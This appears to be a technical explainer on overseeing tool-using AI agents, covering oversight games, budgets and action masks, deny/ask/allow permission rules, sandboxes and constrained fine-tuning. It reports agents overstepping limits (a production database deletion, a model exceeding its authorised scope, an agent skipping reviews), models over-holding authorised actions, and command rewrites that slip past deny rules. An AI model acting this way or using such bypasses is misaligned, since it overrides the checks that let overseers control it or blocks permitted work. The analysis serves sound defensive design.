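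### What the main theorem guarantees

Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that, under two assumptions, if an agent benefits from switching from asking to playing in one state, the switch cannot make the human worse off.

One assumption is that the game is a Markov potential game. The players' expected returns can then be written as

$$V^{\text{AI}}_s = \Phi_s(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{H}}) + U^{\text{AI}}_s(\pi_{\text{H}}), \qquad V^{\text{H}}_s = \Phi_s(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{H}}) + U^{\text{H}}_s(\pi_{\text{AI}}),$$

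where $\Phi_s$, the potential, is the same for both. Each player's remaining term depends only on the other player's policy. The other assumption, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that $U^{\text{H}}_s$ does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Roughly, the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

The human's policy stays the same, so the switch can change the agent's return only through $\Phi_s$. If the agent gains, $\Phi_s$ has risen. The human's return changes by the same amount plus the change in $U^{\text{H}}_s$. That change is not negative, so the human gains too.

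The theorem's two assumptions hold when the players share a reward, but then the theorem is obvious, since whatever helps one player helps the other equally. The payment agent has its own reward. Paying immediately instead of proposing payment raises its return from 6.9 to 10 per claim, but also raises wrongful payments from 2 to 20 per hundred. The theorem does not cover such an agent unless the designer first changes its reward.

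Overman and Bayati also prove a version of the guarantee for rewards that are only nearly the same. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most $\kappa$ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the human's return by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 40, almost as much as the penalty for an unsafe action in their experiment. The guarantee can therefore be weak over long tasks even when the rewards differ only slightly.

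Even when the agent and the human share a reward, the theorem only compares asking a human whose behavior stays fixed with acting without asking. If the human always trusts the agent, an agent that stops asking about an unsafe action raises the shared reward by 0.1, and the action runs either way.

Another theorem shows that if some pair of policies never runs an unsafe action, then one such pair has the lowest oversight cost, and neither player can lower that cost alone without giving up safety. The theorem does not show that two learners will find this pair.

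### Testing the game on tool use

In the first experiment, an agent crossed a grid in which lava had appeared after its training. The human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so overseeing meant replacing the agent's proposed action with a random safe one. The agent and the human learned to avoid the lava completely, and their intervention rate fell from about 50% to 28% of steps.

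The main test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email, payment services or smart locks. In one, a user asks the assistant to place their first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't say what to buy or how much. Overman and Bayati turned each scenario into a small MDP with seven to ten states, some marked as risky. They trained on 114 scenarios and tested on the other 30.

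Over ten training runs, the agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. The other player oversaw in 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones. In a task with three risky steps and five safe ones, the agent would make about three requests, compared with eight if every step had a gate.

The "human" in this test was a second copy of the same language model, trained alongside the agent. It did not get tired, and whenever the agent asked for review in a risky state and the copy chose to oversee, the rules of the MDP ensured a safe result. The test therefore measures whether two learners can agree on when a review is needed, not whether the reviewer would notice the problem. With reviewers who miss more than half of the defects, asking at the right moment would prevent much less harm.

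The agent could also choose whether to ask, and if it played instead, nobody could stop the action. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent defer, and to represent settings where forced intervention is too burdensome. The agent did not ask on 0.6% of risky steps, which may be too many for a payment system. A compulsory gate would cover those steps but would also mean more requests.

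### When each side has private information

In Overman and Bayati's game, both players see the full state. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each player information that the other lacks. The agent knows whether its proposal is dangerous, and the human knows how much they care about the possible outcomes. "Contextual bandit" means one round's action doesn't change the situation in the next, as with the independent claims in the payment example.

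In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is broken and that the shelf will probably topple. The operator cannot see this, but knows that such proposals are dangerous 30% of the time. A safe grab is worth 430 to the operator and a dangerous one −840, so the average is

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49.$$

This is positive, so an operator who learns nothing from the robot's request will allow the grab. The robot expects this, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so it doesn't ask. The shelf falls even though the robot knew of the danger and the operator would have stopped the grab if they had known too.

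The failure disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a danger. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the probability of danger from 30% to 100%. A cautious operator stops the grab, but some operators would accept the risk, and the robot does not know which kind it has. It should ask if the probability of a cautious operator is above $100/840$, or about 12%. This threshold does not depend on how common dangerous proposals are. In the example the probability is 50%, and the shared rule yields an average of 96 more per round than never asking.

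Without that understanding, the operator steps in only if more than $430/(430+840)$, or about 34%, of proposals are dangerous. Tong calls the cases below this level a "slab" of avoidable harm, where the robot has information about the danger and a shutdown would help, but nobody acts.

A request is informative only if the robot sometimes doesn't ask. If it asked before every grab, the operator's estimate would stay at 30% and they would approve every request. Routine permission prompts have the same weakness, so cutting unnecessary requests may make the remaining ones more useful and less tiring.

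If the danger persists over many rounds, an operator who ignores requests can still learn from accidents. In the warehouse, 90% of dangerous grabs drop the item or topple the shelf, so the operator would usually learn after one round, but only once a load had fallen. Alternatively, the robot can keep asking. Tong analyses an operator who takes a request into account only from the next round onwards. One dangerous grab still goes ahead, and a cautious operator then stops the rest. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking in this way is better than never asking if the probability that the operator is cautious is above about 13%.

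Tong's results are mathematical and have not been tested on people. They also assume that the robot and the operator want the same outcome. A payment agent that receives a reward of 10 for every payment would gain nothing by reporting its doubts about a claim, so the company would have to change the agent's reward or make the review compulsory.

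## Masks, gates and multipliers in agents that use tools

A company that wants a person to check its payments can mask "pay at once", so every payment must go through the reviewer. It can instead allow all three actions, set a budget for wrongful payments and let the agent decide when to ask. The payment agent skips the reviewer on one claim in six when the budget is the only constraint.

### How the agent spends a spare budget

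Let $x$ be the share of claims the agent pays at once and $y$ the share it proposes to the reviewer. It refuses the rest. As before, a proposal earns 6.9 on average and leads to 0.02 wrongful payments. The problem is a small linear programme:

$$\max_{x,\,y \ge 0} \; 10x + 6.9y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.2x + 0.02y \le 0.05, \qquad x + y \le 1.$$

An agent that proposes every claim uses 0.02 of its budget, leaving 0.03. Paying a claim at once instead of proposing it earns 3.1 more and adds 0.18 to the expected cost. The remaining budget therefore lets the agent pay $0.03/0.18 = 1/6$ of all claims at once. It proposes the rest, for a return of $10/6 + 6.9 \times 5/6 \approx 7.42$.

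The dual function confirms that no other policy does better:

$$D(\lambda) = 0.05\lambda + \max\big(10 - 0.2\lambda,\; 6.9 - 0.02\lambda,\; 0\big).$$

When $\lambda = 3.1/0.18 \approx 17.2$, paying at once and proposing have the same value, about 6.56, while refusing is worth zero. $D$ then reaches its minimum of 7.42, which equals the policy's return, so the policy is optimal.

Of the 3.1 that the agent gains by skipping a review, 0.5 is the saved fee, 0.8 comes from rightful claims that the reviewer would have refused, and 1.8 comes from wrongful claims that the reviewer would have caught. Of 600 claims, the agent pays 100 without review, and these include 20 of the 30 wrongful payments. The reviewer mistakenly approves the other 10.

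When a budget is the only constraint, a better reviewer does not reduce harm. If the reviewer caught every wrongful claim, proposals would use none of the budget, but the agent would pay a quarter of all claims without review and still make five wrongful payments per hundred. The training algorithm produces this result by design, because it lowers the multiplier whenever costs are below the budget, which reduces the penalty for skipping reviews.

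With "pay at once" masked, $x = 0$ and the best choice is $y = 1$. The return is 6.9.

| Rule | Paid at once | Proposed | Refused | Return per claim | Wrongful payments per 100 claims | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, no reviewer | 25% | – | 75% | 2.50 | 5 | 50 |
| Budget, with reviewer | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 7.42 | 5 | 17.2 |
| Budget and mask | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.90 | 2 | 0 |

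For every hundred claims, the mask lowers the return by about 52 and prevents three wrongful payments, so the return falls by about 17.2 for each wrongful payment prevented. With the mask in place, a better reviewer does reduce harm, because the agent cannot respond by skipping more reviews.

Without a mask, a lower budget or a fixed penalty would produce the same behaviour only under some conditions. A budget of 0.02 leaves nothing to spare while 20% of claims are wrongful. If that share fell to 10%, proposing every claim would use only 0.01, and the agent would pay 11% of claims at once. A fixed penalty of 100 per wrongful payment would make the agent propose every claim if each payment earns 10. On claims that earn 100 each, skipping the review gains 26.5 and adds only 18 in expected penalties, so the agent would pay those at once.

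### An order of operations for one step

A system that combines the mechanisms can handle each step of training as follows:

1. Put everything the rules depend on into the state, such as pending proposals and the number of reviews so far that day.
2. Mask every action that the rules never allow in that state.
3. Let the policy choose among the remaining actions.
4. Check the completed proposal, including amounts and recipients, against the hard constraints, and discard it if it breaks one.
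5. Send the proposal to the reviewer if it needs approval, and otherwise run it.
6. If the reviewer approves, repeat the check in the current state and then run the action. If not, run the fallback.
7. Record the proposal, the verdict, the executed action, the reward and the costs.
8. After each batch of steps, update the policy and the multipliers.

Once training ends, updates stop, but the masks, checks and gate have to stay.

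Forbidden actions should never reach the reviewer, who might approve one by mistake. A reviewer who approves 10% of wrongful claims could also approve one in ten forbidden proposals, and would spend time reviewing all of them.

Multipliers suit limits on averages, and the limit on review load is often an average. Suppose reviewers can read an average of 60 claims per hundred. With immediate payment masked, the agent proposes 60% of claims and refuses the rest, for a return of $0.6 \times 6.9 = 4.14$. The multiplier on reviews is 6.9, which is what the company would gain from one more review. Without the mask, the agent would respond to the shortage of reviewers by paying 19% of claims immediately.

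Each proposal adds to the review load as soon as it is made, whatever the verdict, while a wrongful payment counts as a cost only if the payment goes through. If the reviewers can never read more than 60 claims in a day, that limit is a hard constraint, and the system needs a counter in the state and a mask that blocks further proposals when the counter reaches 60.

### Deny, ask and allow rules

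An agent built on a language model acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool, such as email or a database, and gives its arguments. A surrounding program decides whether to run the call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 such systems in production as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can access, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, and 14 accept written policies.

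Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three types of rule. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule sends it to the user for approval, and an allow rule lets it run without a prompt. The program checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies all commands that begin with `aws`, an allow rule for `aws s3 ls` has no effect.

A deny rule on a whole tool works like an action mask, because the program removes the tool from the model's context. A deny rule on a pattern, such as commands that begin with `rm`, works like a check after the proposal. The model can still write the command, but the program blocks it.

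Docker's agent configuration uses a different order, checking deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. Suppose a user allows all `git` commands but adds an ask rule for `git push`, which sends code to a server. Claude Code asks before running `git push`, while Docker's software runs it without asking because the allow rule matches first. Users of Docker's software have to narrow the allow rule so that it doesn't cover `git push`.

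In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe an approval gate that follows the same order as Docker's, with a person deciding every case that no deny or allow rule covers. They suggest sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. By that standard, a payment agent could save a draft without asking but would need approval to send money.

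*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives to having a person approve every action in advance: reviewing results after the agent acts but before they become final, and asking for approval only when a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or low confidence. Reviewing results works for edits to a copy of a file, but it comes too late for a bank transfer.

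Users can weaken these gates as they work. When a user of Claude Code approves a shell command and chooses "don't ask again", the program saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same project. In the gated dynamics, this rule raises the approval probability for that kind of proposal to 1. Wang and colleagues call the gradual widening of permissions "scope creep", and note that the systems they studied have no principled way to narrow permissions again.

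The program enforces permission rules whatever the model tries to do, but it does not enforce written instructions to the model. Wang and colleagues compare relying on those instructions to asking the agent to promise to behave, since the model that might misbehave also interprets the policy.

### Why a rule on a tool's name is not enough

A rule on a tool's name and arguments can control what happens if the tool does only one thing. For example, a payment tool that takes a claim number and an amount is easy to check. A command line can run almost any program, so its name indicates very little about what a call will do.

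When rules match the text of a command, a deny rule can miss another way of writing the same command, and an allow rule can permit more than the user intended. Anthropic's documentation gives examples of both.

| Rule | What it is meant to do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deny commands that begin with `git push` | Stop the agent from sending code to a server | Does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing |
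| Match `curl http://github.com/` | Single out web requests to GitHub | Does not match the same request over `https`, or with the address in a variable |
| Allow `devbox run` with any ending | Let the agent run commands in a development environment | Also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes files |

Claude Code reduces these risks by splitting compound commands into parts. It runs the whole command without a prompt only if every part qualifies, and it applies a deny rule if any part matches that rule. If it cannot fully parse a command, it prompts the user. These choices may stop a safe command to avoid running an unsafe one. Anthropic still warns that a deny or ask rule on shell commands is not a security boundary around the program it names.

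A set of rules, like an action mask, has to cover every way of causing the forbidden outcome. An agent that can write and run its own scripts has too many ways of causing it for any list of patterns to cover.

The operating system can directly restrict what a command does. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the command and all the processes it starts can reach, however the agent writes the command. According to a University of Vermont support page, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in tool for reading files, which permission rules control. A system therefore needs both a sandbox and permission rules. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish the two by their roles, with the sandbox determining what the agent can touch and permission rules determining when it must ask.

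How well a sandbox protects live systems depends on its settings. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task.

Suppose the payment agent has a command line as well as its payment tool. Masking the "pay at once" action does not stop the agent from writing a script that contacts the bank. The company would do better to keep the bank password outside the sandbox, in a separate program that sends money only with the reviewer's approval.

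### Masks on tokens

A language model writes a tool call one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Constrained decoding applies a mask at each step. A program tracks which tokens could still lead to a valid call, sets the logits of all others to minus infinity and samples from the rest. The model then cannot name a tool that doesn't exist or leave out a required argument.

The program has to look ahead, as a shield does. If it allowed a token that left no way to complete a valid call, the model would reach a point where every next token was forbidden.

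Masking tokens can change the model's choices more than masking whole actions. Suppose the payment agent writes "pay", "propose" or "refuse", and each word takes two tokens. The model starts with "p" 90% of the time and "r" 10% of the time. After "p", it continues with "ay" 99% of the time and "ropose" 1% of the time. After "r", it always writes "efuse".

| Action | No mask | Mask on whole actions | Mask on tokens |
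|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Propose | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| Refuse | 10% | 91.7% | 10% |

Without a mask, the model is about 11 times as likely to refuse as to propose. A mask on whole actions keeps this ratio, but a mask on tokens reverses it. The program masks "ay" only after the model has written "p", so the model can only continue with "ropose". Both masks prevent immediate payment, but about 11 times as many claims go to the reviewer with the token mask. The designer can avoid this distortion by giving each action its own single token.

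Constrained decoding enforces the form of a tool call. It can limit a payment tool to amounts of at most three digits, but it cannot check whether a claim should be paid. It also does little to restrict a command-line tool, whose argument is free text. Zhou and colleagues recommend converting the model's output into a typed command that the surrounding program checks against current permissions before running it. The program can then apply rules that depend on information outside the text, such as whether the claim has already been paid.

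### Fine-tuning under a constraint

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so that it proposes fewer harmful actions. With a prompt $u$, a response $y$, a reward model $R$ and a cost model $C$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(u,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(u,y)\big] \le d.$$

The middle term keeps the model close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy is

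$$\pi(y \mid u) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid u)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(u,y) - \lambda\, C(u,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The exponential is never zero, so the trained model can still produce any response that the reference model could. Suppose the reference model makes a forbidden tool call on 10% of tasks, the call has a constraint cost of 1, and all responses earn the same reward. With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the trained model makes the call on about 0.075% of tasks. A permission rule that matched the call would block the remaining calls too.

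The standard early method is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of responses. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, and adjusted a multiplier during PPO training. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%.

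The cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores, and the constraint limits only the average score. If every safe response scored −2 and every harmful one 8, a limit of zero would allow up to 20% of responses to be harmful. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that also process images, and reports improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. These percentages do not show how many responses are still harmful.

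A checker's verdicts can serve as training data for agents that use tools. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a web agent whose checker passes or fails each step. The method finds two attempts that reached the same page, where one took an action that passed and the other took one that failed, and trains the model to prefer the passing action. Comparing whole attempts would also penalise the good steps in a failed attempt, and Verma cites a loss of about 6.5% in success rate from doing so.

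The training program also has to separate what the model wrote from what it received. Verma trains only on the model's own reasoning, tool calls and answers, because a model trained to predict tool results learns to invent them. If an agent needs human approval to act, training it to predict the approval messages could likewise teach it to write its own approvals.

OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model exceeded its authorised scope in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The case illustrates why important limits need enforcement outside the model as well as training. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, and had recently resumed training its most capable systems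 after cutting off their internet access.

### How well models judge when to ask

Rules cannot anticipate every case, so many systems also have a model judge whether an action needs approval. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests this judgement on 106 written scenarios set in workplaces such as banks, hospitals and software companies. Each scenario gives a request, a proposed action and the available evidence. The model must either let the action proceed (correct in 56 scenarios) or hold it for review (correct in 50).

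The study tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with five trials per scenario, and scored the majority answer. Models held 28.1% of the actions that should have proceeded and allowed 1.0% of those they should have held.

The scenarios include 24 based on real incidents and 13 "mirrors", which resemble well-known incidents but contain evidence that the action is authorised. In one incident scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a calculation that a legal check has found unlawful. All 30 combinations held the action. In its mirror, the agent has one notice to send, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's records and due process. Only six combinations let it proceed. Accuracy was 98.5% on the incidents and 63.8% on the mirrors.

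More reasoning did not reliably help. It cut wrongful holds from 80.4% to 44.6% for the small model GPT-5.4 nano, but raised them from 14.3% to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the best overall score with reasoning set to minimal. Some models were also inconsistent across trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning had the highest majority-vote accuracy, 93.4%, but answered all five trials correctly in only 79.2% of scenarios.

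The size of the imbalance depends on the labels, which Serdar and Mertayak wrote themselves. The majority label from three other raters matched theirs on 87.7% of scenarios. Using those raters' labels raises wrongful holds to 41.1%, lowers wrongful permissions to 0.36%, and shrinks the gap between incidents and mirrors to about 4 percentage points. The difficulty of the mirrors is therefore much less certain than the general tendency to hold too often.

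The instructions, which told models to ask when an action was "external", "sensitive" or "costly", among other things, may also have contributed. A debt notice is arguably all three even when the evidence supports it, so a model that held the action might have been following its instructions. Serdar and Mertayak did not test other wordings. Their scenarios also describe actions but do not run them, and the models date from before June 2026.

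Even a moderate rate of unnecessary holds can overwhelm a reviewer when few actions are dangerous. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions need approval, and the agent errs at the benchmark's average rates. It would send the reviewer nearly all of those 20, plus about 275 actions that need no approval. The reviewer would find a reason to refuse in only about 7% of requests, and might stop reading them carefully.

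Serdar and Mertayak propose training models to hold back fewer authorised actions, but would count this as an improvement only if the models did not allow more unsafe actions. This is a constrained problem, with the current rate of unsafe permissions as the limit. A multiplier can enforce that limit on average during training. Any action that must never run without approval still needs an ask rule, because the model may misjudge it.

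### Training on copies

Reinforcement learning requires an agent to try actions whose effects it doesn't know, which is dangerous if the actions are real. Verma therefore advises against training or evaluating an agent on a live system where its actions have side effects, and specifies what the agent may use at each stage.

| Stage | Environment | Irreversible actions | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
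| Learning from recorded examples | Logs | No | No |
| Learning from preferences | Logs and checker verdicts | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Sandbox or simulated server | No | No |
| Final tests | Dry-run mode, without real effects | No | Maybe |
| Use | Live system | Only within limits on scope and rate | For risky actions |

Verma also recommends measures beyond task completion, such as how often the agent breaks a constraint, asks for clarification, gets stuck in a loop or hands a task to a person.

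This plan leaves out the reviewer until late in the process, so the agent learns the dynamics of a world without refusals. The designer can add a simulated reviewer to the sandbox, but its approval rates have to resemble the real ones. If the real reviewer approves only 4% of a class of claims, each proposal loses 0.1 on average. In a sandbox that approves everything, the same proposal earns 9.5, so the agent learns to submit every one.
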